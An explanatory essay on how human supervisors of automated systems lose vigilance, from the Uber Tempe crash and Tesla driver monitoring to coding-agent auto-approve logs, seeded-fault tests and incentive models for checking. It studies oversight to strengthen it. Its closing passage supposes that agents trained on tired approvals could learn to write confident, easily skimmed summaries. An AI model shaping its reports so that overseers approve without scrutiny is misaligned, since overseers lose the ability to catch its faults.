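Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

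The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction.

She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Even if the software had never failed dangerously on those trips, her record would, by the earlier formula, still be consistent with a failure on about one trip in 25. Uber's whole fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, which is much better evidence about the route's ordinary hazards. But that count is weak evidence of how the software handled a pedestrian crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk.

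The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and ruled out fatigue. A vigilance decrement, or gradual loss of concentration, also fits poorly, because she had put the phone in place about 15 minutes before setting off and the show was already playing before the car reached a public road. She more likely decided that the car needed little watching.

She may also have expected nobody to check. Uber banned phone use and had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Even so, reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Since supervisors reviewed so little of the video, many more operators may have broken the rule.

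Uber had also removed or weakened several safeguards:

- About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car. That person had logged unusual events, a job that a new tablet made easier, but could also spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention.
- The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.
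- The software paused for a second before emergency braking, to avoid braking hard for a false alarm, and gave the operator no alert during the pause. After it, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just make it less severe.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its own emergency braking turned on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by a British research centre also found that a standard Volvo would stop in time or slow significantly.

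If people adjust how careful they are to how protected they are, removing safeguards should make them more careful. The operator had less protection than Uber's earlier crews and still looked away. Her behavior fits complacency better than risk compensation, but one trip is weak evidence because it doesn't show how she would have behaved with a colleague beside her. She also may not have been thinking about the missing safeguards.

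The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the term "automation complacency" blames the operator's state of mind, when so many routine laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong, because the operator chose to stream a show. But the NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, so Uber could have foreseen the problem and designed the job differently.

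When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second employee, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Driver monitoring and mixed messages in 2026

Many cars with partial automation now have driver monitoring, which uses sensors to judge whether the driver is paying attention. After a 2016 crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect and respond to inattention. IIHS found these safeguards too weak when it published its first ratings of them in March 2024. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was watching the road, and that many gave reminders too late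 or too gently.

US regulators have repeatedly acted over Tesla's systems. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to get drivers to pay more attention while using Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has since opened investigations into Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that also responds to traffic signals and changes lanes.

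One investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and follows several crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated another, covering 3.2 million cars, over concerns that the system may not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. Both mainly concern what the software does, but a driver who relies on warnings may not know to take over if the system fails to give one.

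In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on drivers who misuse these systems. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested what happens when drivers use hats or sunglasses to interfere with the monitoring camera. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and defeating the monitoring.

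Videos like these prove that some people defeat the safeguards, but not how many. People post unusual behaviour because it attracts attention, and a rise in videos could reflect more cars or more interest in filming.

Tesla tells drivers that both systems require them to be "fully attentive" with their hands on the wheel. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*, reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared a video of a 98-year-old who said that he did not watch the road. In November, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasted Musk's claim that the system "enables safer mobility" for older people with Tesla's fine print, which still requires them to watch the road. Drivers who need the most help from the system may also be the least able to supervise it.

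Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). In the United States it is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Names and advertising could lead drivers to trust a system before they have used it, which may be one reason some of the Volvo drivers were distracted from the start.

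Heavy use can add to that trust. Some Tesla owners use Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). It is still a Level 2 system, however, and they remain responsible for the car.

Not every crash involving partial automation results from complacency. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). But Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that one fatal crash happened after the driver had overridden the software. Investigators need to establish who was in control and what the driver was doing before they attribute a crash to too much trust.

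### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Drivers and people who supervise agents both watch software that usually works and must step in when it doesn't. Their situations differ mainly in how soon a failure causes harm, who suffers it, and how many systems one person has to watch.

A driver may have only seconds to prevent a crash. The Tempe operator looked down for five seconds, which was long enough for one to happen. A moment's inattention is much less dangerous in most agent work, because permission prompts wait for an answer and developers can undo most bad edits. The exception is an action that runs without a prompt and can't be reversed, such as sending private data to a stranger. A developer who relies on interrupting such an action has to react in time, much as a driver does.

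Drivers also risk injury, which should give them a strong reason to watch. If some still look away, people who risk only a colleague's time or a customer's data might take even less care. But drivers may judge, often correctly, that a crash on any one trip is very unlikely. Agents make small mistakes more often, which could keep a supervisor alert. The person who died in Tempe was outside the car, so even the risk to that operator was a poor measure of the stakes.

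Supervising several agents at once may be harder than watching one car. A developer who divides their attention equally among three agents can watch each for only a third of the time. The distracted operator in Tempe looked at the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, which left about two-thirds for watching the road. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the developer can read the agents' logs later and many of the agents' actions are harmless. But managing several agents creates the competition for attention that produced complacency in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment.

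An agent's work is also more varied than keeping a car in its lane. It may fix a test in the morning and change a database in the afternoon. If the agent's performance visibly varies between tasks, its supervisor might stay more alert, as people did when the simulated aircraft's monitoring routine varied. But if the agent fails only on rare and unfamiliar tasks, the supervisor may not see the variation until something goes wrong.

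Attention is also harder to measure in agent work. A camera can show that a driver is looking at a phone, but a developer may look at a command without understanding it, just as the people who inspected circuit boards after a robot seemed to examine them but missed defects. How Tesla drivers handled reminders probably applies to agent work better than any crash statistic does, because it depends on how people learn to satisfy a check, not on speed or physical danger. If a company required developers to click a button every ten minutes to confirm they were watching an agent, many would probably learn to click it without looking at what the agent was doing.

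## Experience with reliable agents: usage logs and experiments

Within a month, the drivers in the Tesla study had learned how long they could ignore the road. People who use AI agents for months may similarly learn how long they can leave an agent unchecked, or they may learn which checks are worth making. Usage logs show that experienced users supervise agents differently from newcomers, but the logs don't show which group catches more mistakes.

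### Auto-approve and interruptions in Claude Code

In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

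Anthropic concludes that users change their strategy as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Many users seem to want to supervise this way. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. But 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which a supervisor who waits for visible trouble would miss.

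Learned trust would also explain the rise in auto-approve. Anthropic points out that the rise is gradual, which is consistent with trust building up slowly. The trust may be deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions could have fallen because the agent improved or because people had stopped watching.

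Some of the change may only reflect users finding a setting. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so even people who had always wanted auto-approve had to find it and turn it on.

Turning on auto-approve could itself raise the interruption rate. A user who sees a bad command in a permission prompt can refuse it, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% on auto-approve. The overall rate is then 5% when a fifth of turns run on auto-approve and 9% when two-fifths do, which matches the rise Anthropic found. The real gap is probably smaller, but even a gap of ten points would explain half the rise without anyone becoming more watchful.

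Harder tasks could explain both trends. They need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges, and approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. On Anthropic's public API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Tasks did change around this time. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

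Finally, the people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Anthropic's figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These people may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers always use it and 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 become heavy users, the share using auto-approve rises from 20% of newcomers to 40% of heavy users, although nobody has changed their habits.

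Judging whether supervision got better or worse would require knowing how many faults users caught and how many they missed, which interruption rates don't show. Suppose two users each interrupt 9 turns in 100, and 4 of the 100 contain a harmful action. One user stops all 4 harmful actions, while the other interrupts only harmless turns to add information and misses all 4.

Users in Anthropic's sample also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

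### Newer logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford

Independent logs show a different pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Over eight months in 2026, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project grew from under 20% to over 50%. Interruptions stayed steady, at 4.5% of turns overall. Users corrected or rejected the agent's work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and this share was similar however much of the code the agent wrote.

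These developers handed over more of the coding, but they did not visibly object any less. The study tracks changes by date rather than by each person's experience, so it does not contradict the rise in interruptions that Anthropic found. Developers who publish their sessions may also be more careful than most.

Baumann and colleagues also ran a security scanner on the saved code. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where agents had written nearly all the code, 0.15 where people and agents had shared the work, and 0.12 where people had written it all. Each of these flaws got past the developer, so they are better evidence of missed faults than interruptions are.

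A catch rate still can't be calculated without also counting the flaws that developers removed before saving the code. The agent might have written one flaw per 1,000 lines and developers caught about half, or it might have written 0.5 per 1,000 lines and developers caught almost none. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean that the output was better or that developers looked at it less closely.

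Auto-approve still appears to be common. In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Nearly half of command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and the share with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The same article also reports that testers in the planted-command experiment described earlier stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval rates alone cannot show this change in catch rates. However, if testers who approved quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects which testers got that far. Tiredness, habituation and growing trust in an agent that had requested nothing dangerous could all explain the rest.

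OpenAI's logs suggest that the heaviest users cannot watch their agents closely. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures intensive use partly by how long agents run and how many run at once. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two-thirds of outside users never ran two at once.

An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile had agents working for a total of about 71 hours a day. Over an eight-hour working day, that would mean about nine agents running constantly. Nobody can follow that much work step by step, so these employees must rely on reviewing results, other safeguards or trust.

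People who hand over more work at a time can also get better results. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model rate how well each user understood the task. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusted for the type and value of the work.

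The expertise rating measured knowledge of the task, not time spent with agents. It also depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so good supervision counted as expertise. Verified success could mean that tests passed or the user saved the work, so a session with a hidden fault could count as a success.

### Silent defects in an experiment with 36 programmers

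In an October 2026 study of hidden faults, Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or after repeated success. One said of an AI that was doing well, "Let it do it." Some had chosen to check less, while others noticed that they were checking less only when something went wrong.

The researchers then had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in each task, and had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. Code with silent defects passed the checks, while code with visible failures failed them and a comment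 explained the problem.

In one task, the program had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant who ran the supplied example would see nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far their checking got.

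| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect after these steps | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it. Requiring more checks would not have helped in those cases.

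Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect, although finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

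Experience with agents did not predict success, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. With 36 participants, it could also have missed a modest benefit or harm from experience with agents.

Feedback may help more than experience alone. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice could explain some of this, and one participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

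### How long scrutiny lasts after a failure

A failure can make people pay attention again. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment gives a first indication of how long the renewed attention might last.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the difference is real, a single success undid most of the extra care that followed a visible failure.

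The evidence is limited because the 11 tasks came from only six people and differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but fixed a scheduling program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in only 1 of 12. The reported difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average success rate, but they estimated each average from only 11 or 12 attempts.

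If participants had fixed 2 of the 11 defects in the smaller group instead of 1, the difference between the groups would be well short of significance, with a p-value of about 0.14 in a simple test that treats the tasks as independent. This is possible because Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the two groups add up to 13.

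Having seen a failure also had no overall benefit. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after. This comparison is also confounded, because everyone in the second round had already seen a failure in the first. Dissanayake and colleagues designed the experiment partly to see whether scrutiny would carry over to later tasks, but they call the fading effect suggestive and recommend larger studies that vary the timing of warnings independently.

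If the effect holds up, occasional failures would do little to keep the supervisor of a reliable agent alert. Suppose an agent makes one obvious mistake in 50 tasks, and each mistake makes its supervisor more careful for the next task only. The supervisor would be more careful on about 2% of tasks, and most hidden faults would fall in the other 98%.

### Whether better AI makes people try less

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an early experiment, tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is more accurate. The paper begins with a model of the choice described earlier, between accepting an AI's answer and making the effort to work one out. A simplified version shows how a better AI can make final decisions less accurate. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1, and careful work costs 20 cents and always gives the right answer.

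Careful work earns the worker 80 cents. When the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice earns 75 cents on average, so the worker checks everything and makes no mistakes. When the AI is right 85% of the time, accepting its advice earns 85 cents, so the worker stops checking. The better AI leaves the worker better off but lowers the accuracy of the work from 100% to 85%.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and predict which applicants were good at mathematics. Dell'Acqua could score their predictions against the applicants' results in an international skills test. Some recruiters worked alone, while others had advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

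Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent less time and effort on the applications than those with the 75% accurate AI, and made less accurate decisions. People often cite this result as a warning against AI that is too good.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, however, Collins (2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The two AI groups differed by only one percentage point, and recruiters with the stronger AI would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. They scored about the same as if they had overridden 15% of them at random.

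Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as percentage. The stronger one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the percentage could have changed how hard recruiters worked. Collins thinks the difference in effort is more likely to replicate than the difference in accuracy.

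Later theoretical models differ on when a better AI makes the combined human-AI result worse. In Dell'Acqua's model, this can happen even when workers know exactly how accurate the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) finds that it happens only when workers overrate the AI. The results differ mainly because Dell'Acqua measures the accuracy of each decision, while Qi and Wang measure the total value of the work, including the extra projects that workers complete with the time they save. A developer who checks less and finishes twice as much may therefore do worse by Dell'Acqua's measure but better by Qi and Wang's. The accuracy of each decision matters more when an action could wipe a database.

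*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied reliability directly, but its reviewers were AI models. A Claude model was told what share of another Claude model's drafts contained a defect, and then reviewed them. It could look up to nine facts, enough to cover every line. When the stated defect rate fell tenfold, the average number of lookups fell by about five.

In 96% of individual reviews, the model looked up either nothing or everything, a pattern not visible in the average. It switched between the two when the defect rate was somewhere between 2% and 5%. If people behave similarly, average checking could decline gradually even though each person stops abruptly. The rise in auto-approve might look smooth for the same reason.

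The AI reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where they looked up a line that exposed it, so their extra misses came entirely from checking less. By contrast, the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues sometimes saw the evidence and still missed the defect. Getting people to check more often may therefore prevent fewer misses than it would with these models.

### Trust in the agent or trust in a safeguard

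Most of this evidence fits complacency, or justified trust, better than risk compensation. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, even though the experiment added no protection. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had no new safeguard either. They worked less in response to a more accurate AI adviser, as the effort model predicts when mistakes become less likely. This would be complacency only if they trusted the AI more than its record justified, and on average they seem to have trusted it too little.

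The Claude Code logs are harder to classify. Users may add tests, backups or a sandbox as they gain experience, and then turn on auto-approve because they feel protected. That would be risk compensation, but it would often be sensible, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions on its public API were irreversible. However, Wu and colleagues found no link between autonomy and safeguards in their developer survey, which counts against risk compensation as the main explanation.

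Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment included automatic checks as a safeguard. One participant assumed the code was correct once it had passed them, despite the warning that they covered only basic functions. This looks like risk compensation, but the experiment had no group without checks, so it cannot show whether participants would have looked more closely without them.

In the tasks with visible failures, the agent made a mistake and the checks caught it. Someone who had relaxed because of the checks should have felt safer after seeing them work, while someone who had relaxed because of the agent's record should have become more careful. If the burst of scrutiny after a failure is real, it suggests that participants had been trusting the agent more than the checks.

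## Keeping supervision effective, and testing whether it is

The remedy depends on whether supervisors have come to trust the agent or the safeguard. A planted fault may alert a developer who thinks the agent never fails, but a developer who leaves a check to a colleague needs to know that the colleague isn't doing it.

### Prompts that show consequences

People who misjudge the stakes need better information when they decide. In the branch-deletion incident described earlier, the prompt could have shown "Deletes 14 branches on the team's server. Three contain work that exists nowhere else." instead of the raw command. An ordinary program can determine both facts before it shows the prompt.

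Harm can also build up over several steps. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email the records to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes organising each approval request around the cumulative result of the agent's actions, so that the request to send the email would mention the records.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence could lead people to check less next time.

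Another approach is to make people think before they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest asking supervisors "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments, or having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Both take time and would soon become routine if they appeared at every prompt.

Lowering the stakes may work better than describing them. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. If "delete" moves files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, a careless approval does less damage.

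### Fewer prompts, sorted by risk

The earlier calculation favours giving tired supervisors a short list of requests that includes most of the harmful ones. Research on other kinds of decisions also supports sending people only some of the cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing.

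A filter's confidence alone is a poor guide to which agent actions need human review, because agents' mistakes vary greatly in cost. Suppose a filter is 99% sure that each of two commands is harmless. If a mistake would cost $20 in one case and $100,000 in the other, the expected losses are 20 cents and $1,000, so only the second command deserves a person's attention.

Schedules can help too. At a European airport described below, security officers usually changed position about every 20 minutes, roughly when performance on a long watch has begun to suffer. Developers could similarly alternate between supervising agents and other work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work before the person reviews it. Batch review reduces interruptions but suits only work that someone can undo.

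These measures won't help someone who is fresh and still approves the wrong things, as many of Yan's participants did.

### Seeded faults and airport screening

A seeded fault is a known error that someone places in a supervisor's workload to measure how often the supervisor catches such errors. Seeded faults may also counter complacency by giving supervisors something to find.

Many airports do this with threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. When a security officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. EU rules require extra training for officers who miss too many projected threats.

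In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. The average pass rate in covert tests was 79%, and a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on projected threats would pass about 85%.

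Screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items. The catch rate on seeded items is therefore better for comparing people or tracking changes than for estimating how much real harm gets through.

One reason may be that some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of images. About a third of the images showed a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores appears small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that removing the one kind of flaw that made threats easier to spot would raise the miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

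Assessing one person fairly takes many seeded faults. Buser and colleagues needed an average of 214 per screener to reach a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before scores have consequences for individuals.

Suppose a developer answers 50 prompts a day and 3% are planted. One developer would take about 143 working days to answer 214 planted prompts, while a team of 20 would take about seven. If developers vary about as much as screeners, an employer can use planted faults to detect that a team's supervision is getting worse long before it can fairly single out one person.

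The airport data do not show whether projected threats make screeners more vigilant, because there was no comparison group without them. Laboratory evidence is mixed:

- *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback reliably reduced misses of rare targets. The benefit came from people expecting more targets, and the planted ones probably need to resemble the real ones.
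- *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms.
- *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen.

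For agents, this suggests planting several kinds of fault, because developers who see only planted deletions may get better at spotting deletions but not data leaks. A planted command must also do nothing if the developer approves it.

Seeding can itself create a false sense of security. A screener who reports a threat and learns that the system projected nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well.

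Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a supervisor misses a planted fault, this could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure rather than supervise well.

### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that paying people to check carefully becomes more expensive for companies as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

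The difficulty is that an employer can see whether finished work is correct but not how hard the worker checked it. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the worker values at $1 and catches 60% of the AI's errors. The company pays a bonus for each correct result. Checking earns the worker a bonus they would otherwise have lost only if the AI made an error and the check catches it, so the worker will check only if

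bonus × AI error rate × 0.6 ≥ $1

| AI error rate | Chance that checking changes the result | Smallest bonus that motivates checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | $17 |
| 1% | 0.6% | $167 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | $1,667 |

Because the AI is nearly always right, a worker who never checks still earns nearly every bonus, so the company pays mostly for the AI's accuracy.

Suppose the AI makes errors on 1% of tasks and each uncaught error costs $1,000. Checking a task is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $6 for $1 of effort. But motivating people to check with bonuses would cost about $166 per task, while leaving every error in place would cost an average of $10 per task, so the company would rationally give up the checks. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, companies may also delay adopting AI or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

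More elaborate bonus schemes do not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any payment based only on the accuracy of the work, including payment based on random spot checks, must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Their solution is to pay workers for catching seeded faults. Suppose the company in the example deliberately makes the AI fail in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus only when the worker corrects one of those failures. A worker who checks every task earns the bonus on 3% of them, so a bonus of $33.33 covers the $1 of effort per task. The company pays an average of $1 per task, no matter how rarely the AI fails on its own.

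The scheme works only if workers know about it but can't tell the planted faults from other work without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest planting past AI mistakes that people have since corrected. They tested the method only in simulations that assume workers respond rationally to pay.

A company that adopted the scheme for approving agents' actions would also have to penalise false refusals. Otherwise, a supervisor could earn every bonus by refusing everything.

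The model leaves out professional pride, reputation and the risk of losing a job, which all give people reasons to check without a bonus. Fining workers for each error they miss would cost the company less than paying bonuses, because it would rarely have to compensate them for fines. But the fine would have to be as large as the bonuses in the table, and few employers could fine someone $1,667 for one mistake.

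Making checks easier avoids some of these problems. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier. In the example, halving the inspection effort would halve the bonus needed.

### Naming who checks what

Someone who relies on another safeguard may need only an accurate account of what it does, rather than a bonus or a warning. A company using Claude Code's auto mode might tell its developers: "The reviewer examines shell commands and web requests, but not edits inside the project. Priya reads those before release." This is more useful than a general accuracy figure because it shows what a person still needs to check carefully.

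Naming one person for each check also makes social loafing less likely, but that person needs the means to act. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, recommend that organisations specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun or challenge a result, and count this as part of the person's workload. Mitchell and colleagues add that the checker should not benefit from approval, a condition that a developer working alone to a deadline cannot meet.

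Most of the evidence for these measures comes from research into other kinds of teamwork. A company could at least test whether its statement is clear by asking developers which of several actions the safeguard would examine.

### Whether to make safeguards less visible

Hedlund's visibility condition suggests that a company could instead run an automated reviewer without telling its developers, who might then keep reading commands as carefully as before.

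The first objection is that this is dishonest, because the company would be letting developers believe they are the only protection so that they work harder. If developers found out, they might also stop believing the company's warnings about real gaps.

Secrecy also wastes effort. In the earlier example of a reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions, a supervisor who knows about the reviewer glances at each action, and the expected loss is $1.36. A supervisor who doesn't know about it reads carefully, which lowers the expected loss to $0.68 but takes $1.75 more in effort. Secrecy therefore costs more than it saves unless each harmful action does at least about $2,600 of damage, more than two and a half times the $1,000 the supervisor takes into account. If the damage is that high, the company could tell the supervisor the full amount instead of keeping the reviewer secret.

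Passi and Singh give a further reason for openness, arguing that people can intervene effectively only if they know what a system can and cannot do. A developer who does not know about the reviewer cannot explain why the agent keeps changing its approach after hidden refusals.

A safeguard can be unobtrusive without being secret. Drivers can read about automatic emergency braking in the manual, but the car doesn't remind them of it on every trip. A company could likewise explain once what a reviewer covers and leave reassuring messages such as "protected" out of each prompt. The company should probably still report what the reviewer blocks, because these reports show developers that the agent makes mistakes, though they may also increase developers' trust in the reviewer.

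### Whether supervisors can do the job

These remedies depend on supervisors being able to catch the faults if they try, which Mitchell and colleagues dispute. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who let agents do the work lose the skill, attention and knowledge of the task that they need to supervise it. This extends a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation leaves operators out of practice for the emergencies in which they have to take over.

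They also describe a possible feedback loop. If AI developers treat approval as a sign of success, approvals from tired people may train agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make it even easier to approve without thinking.

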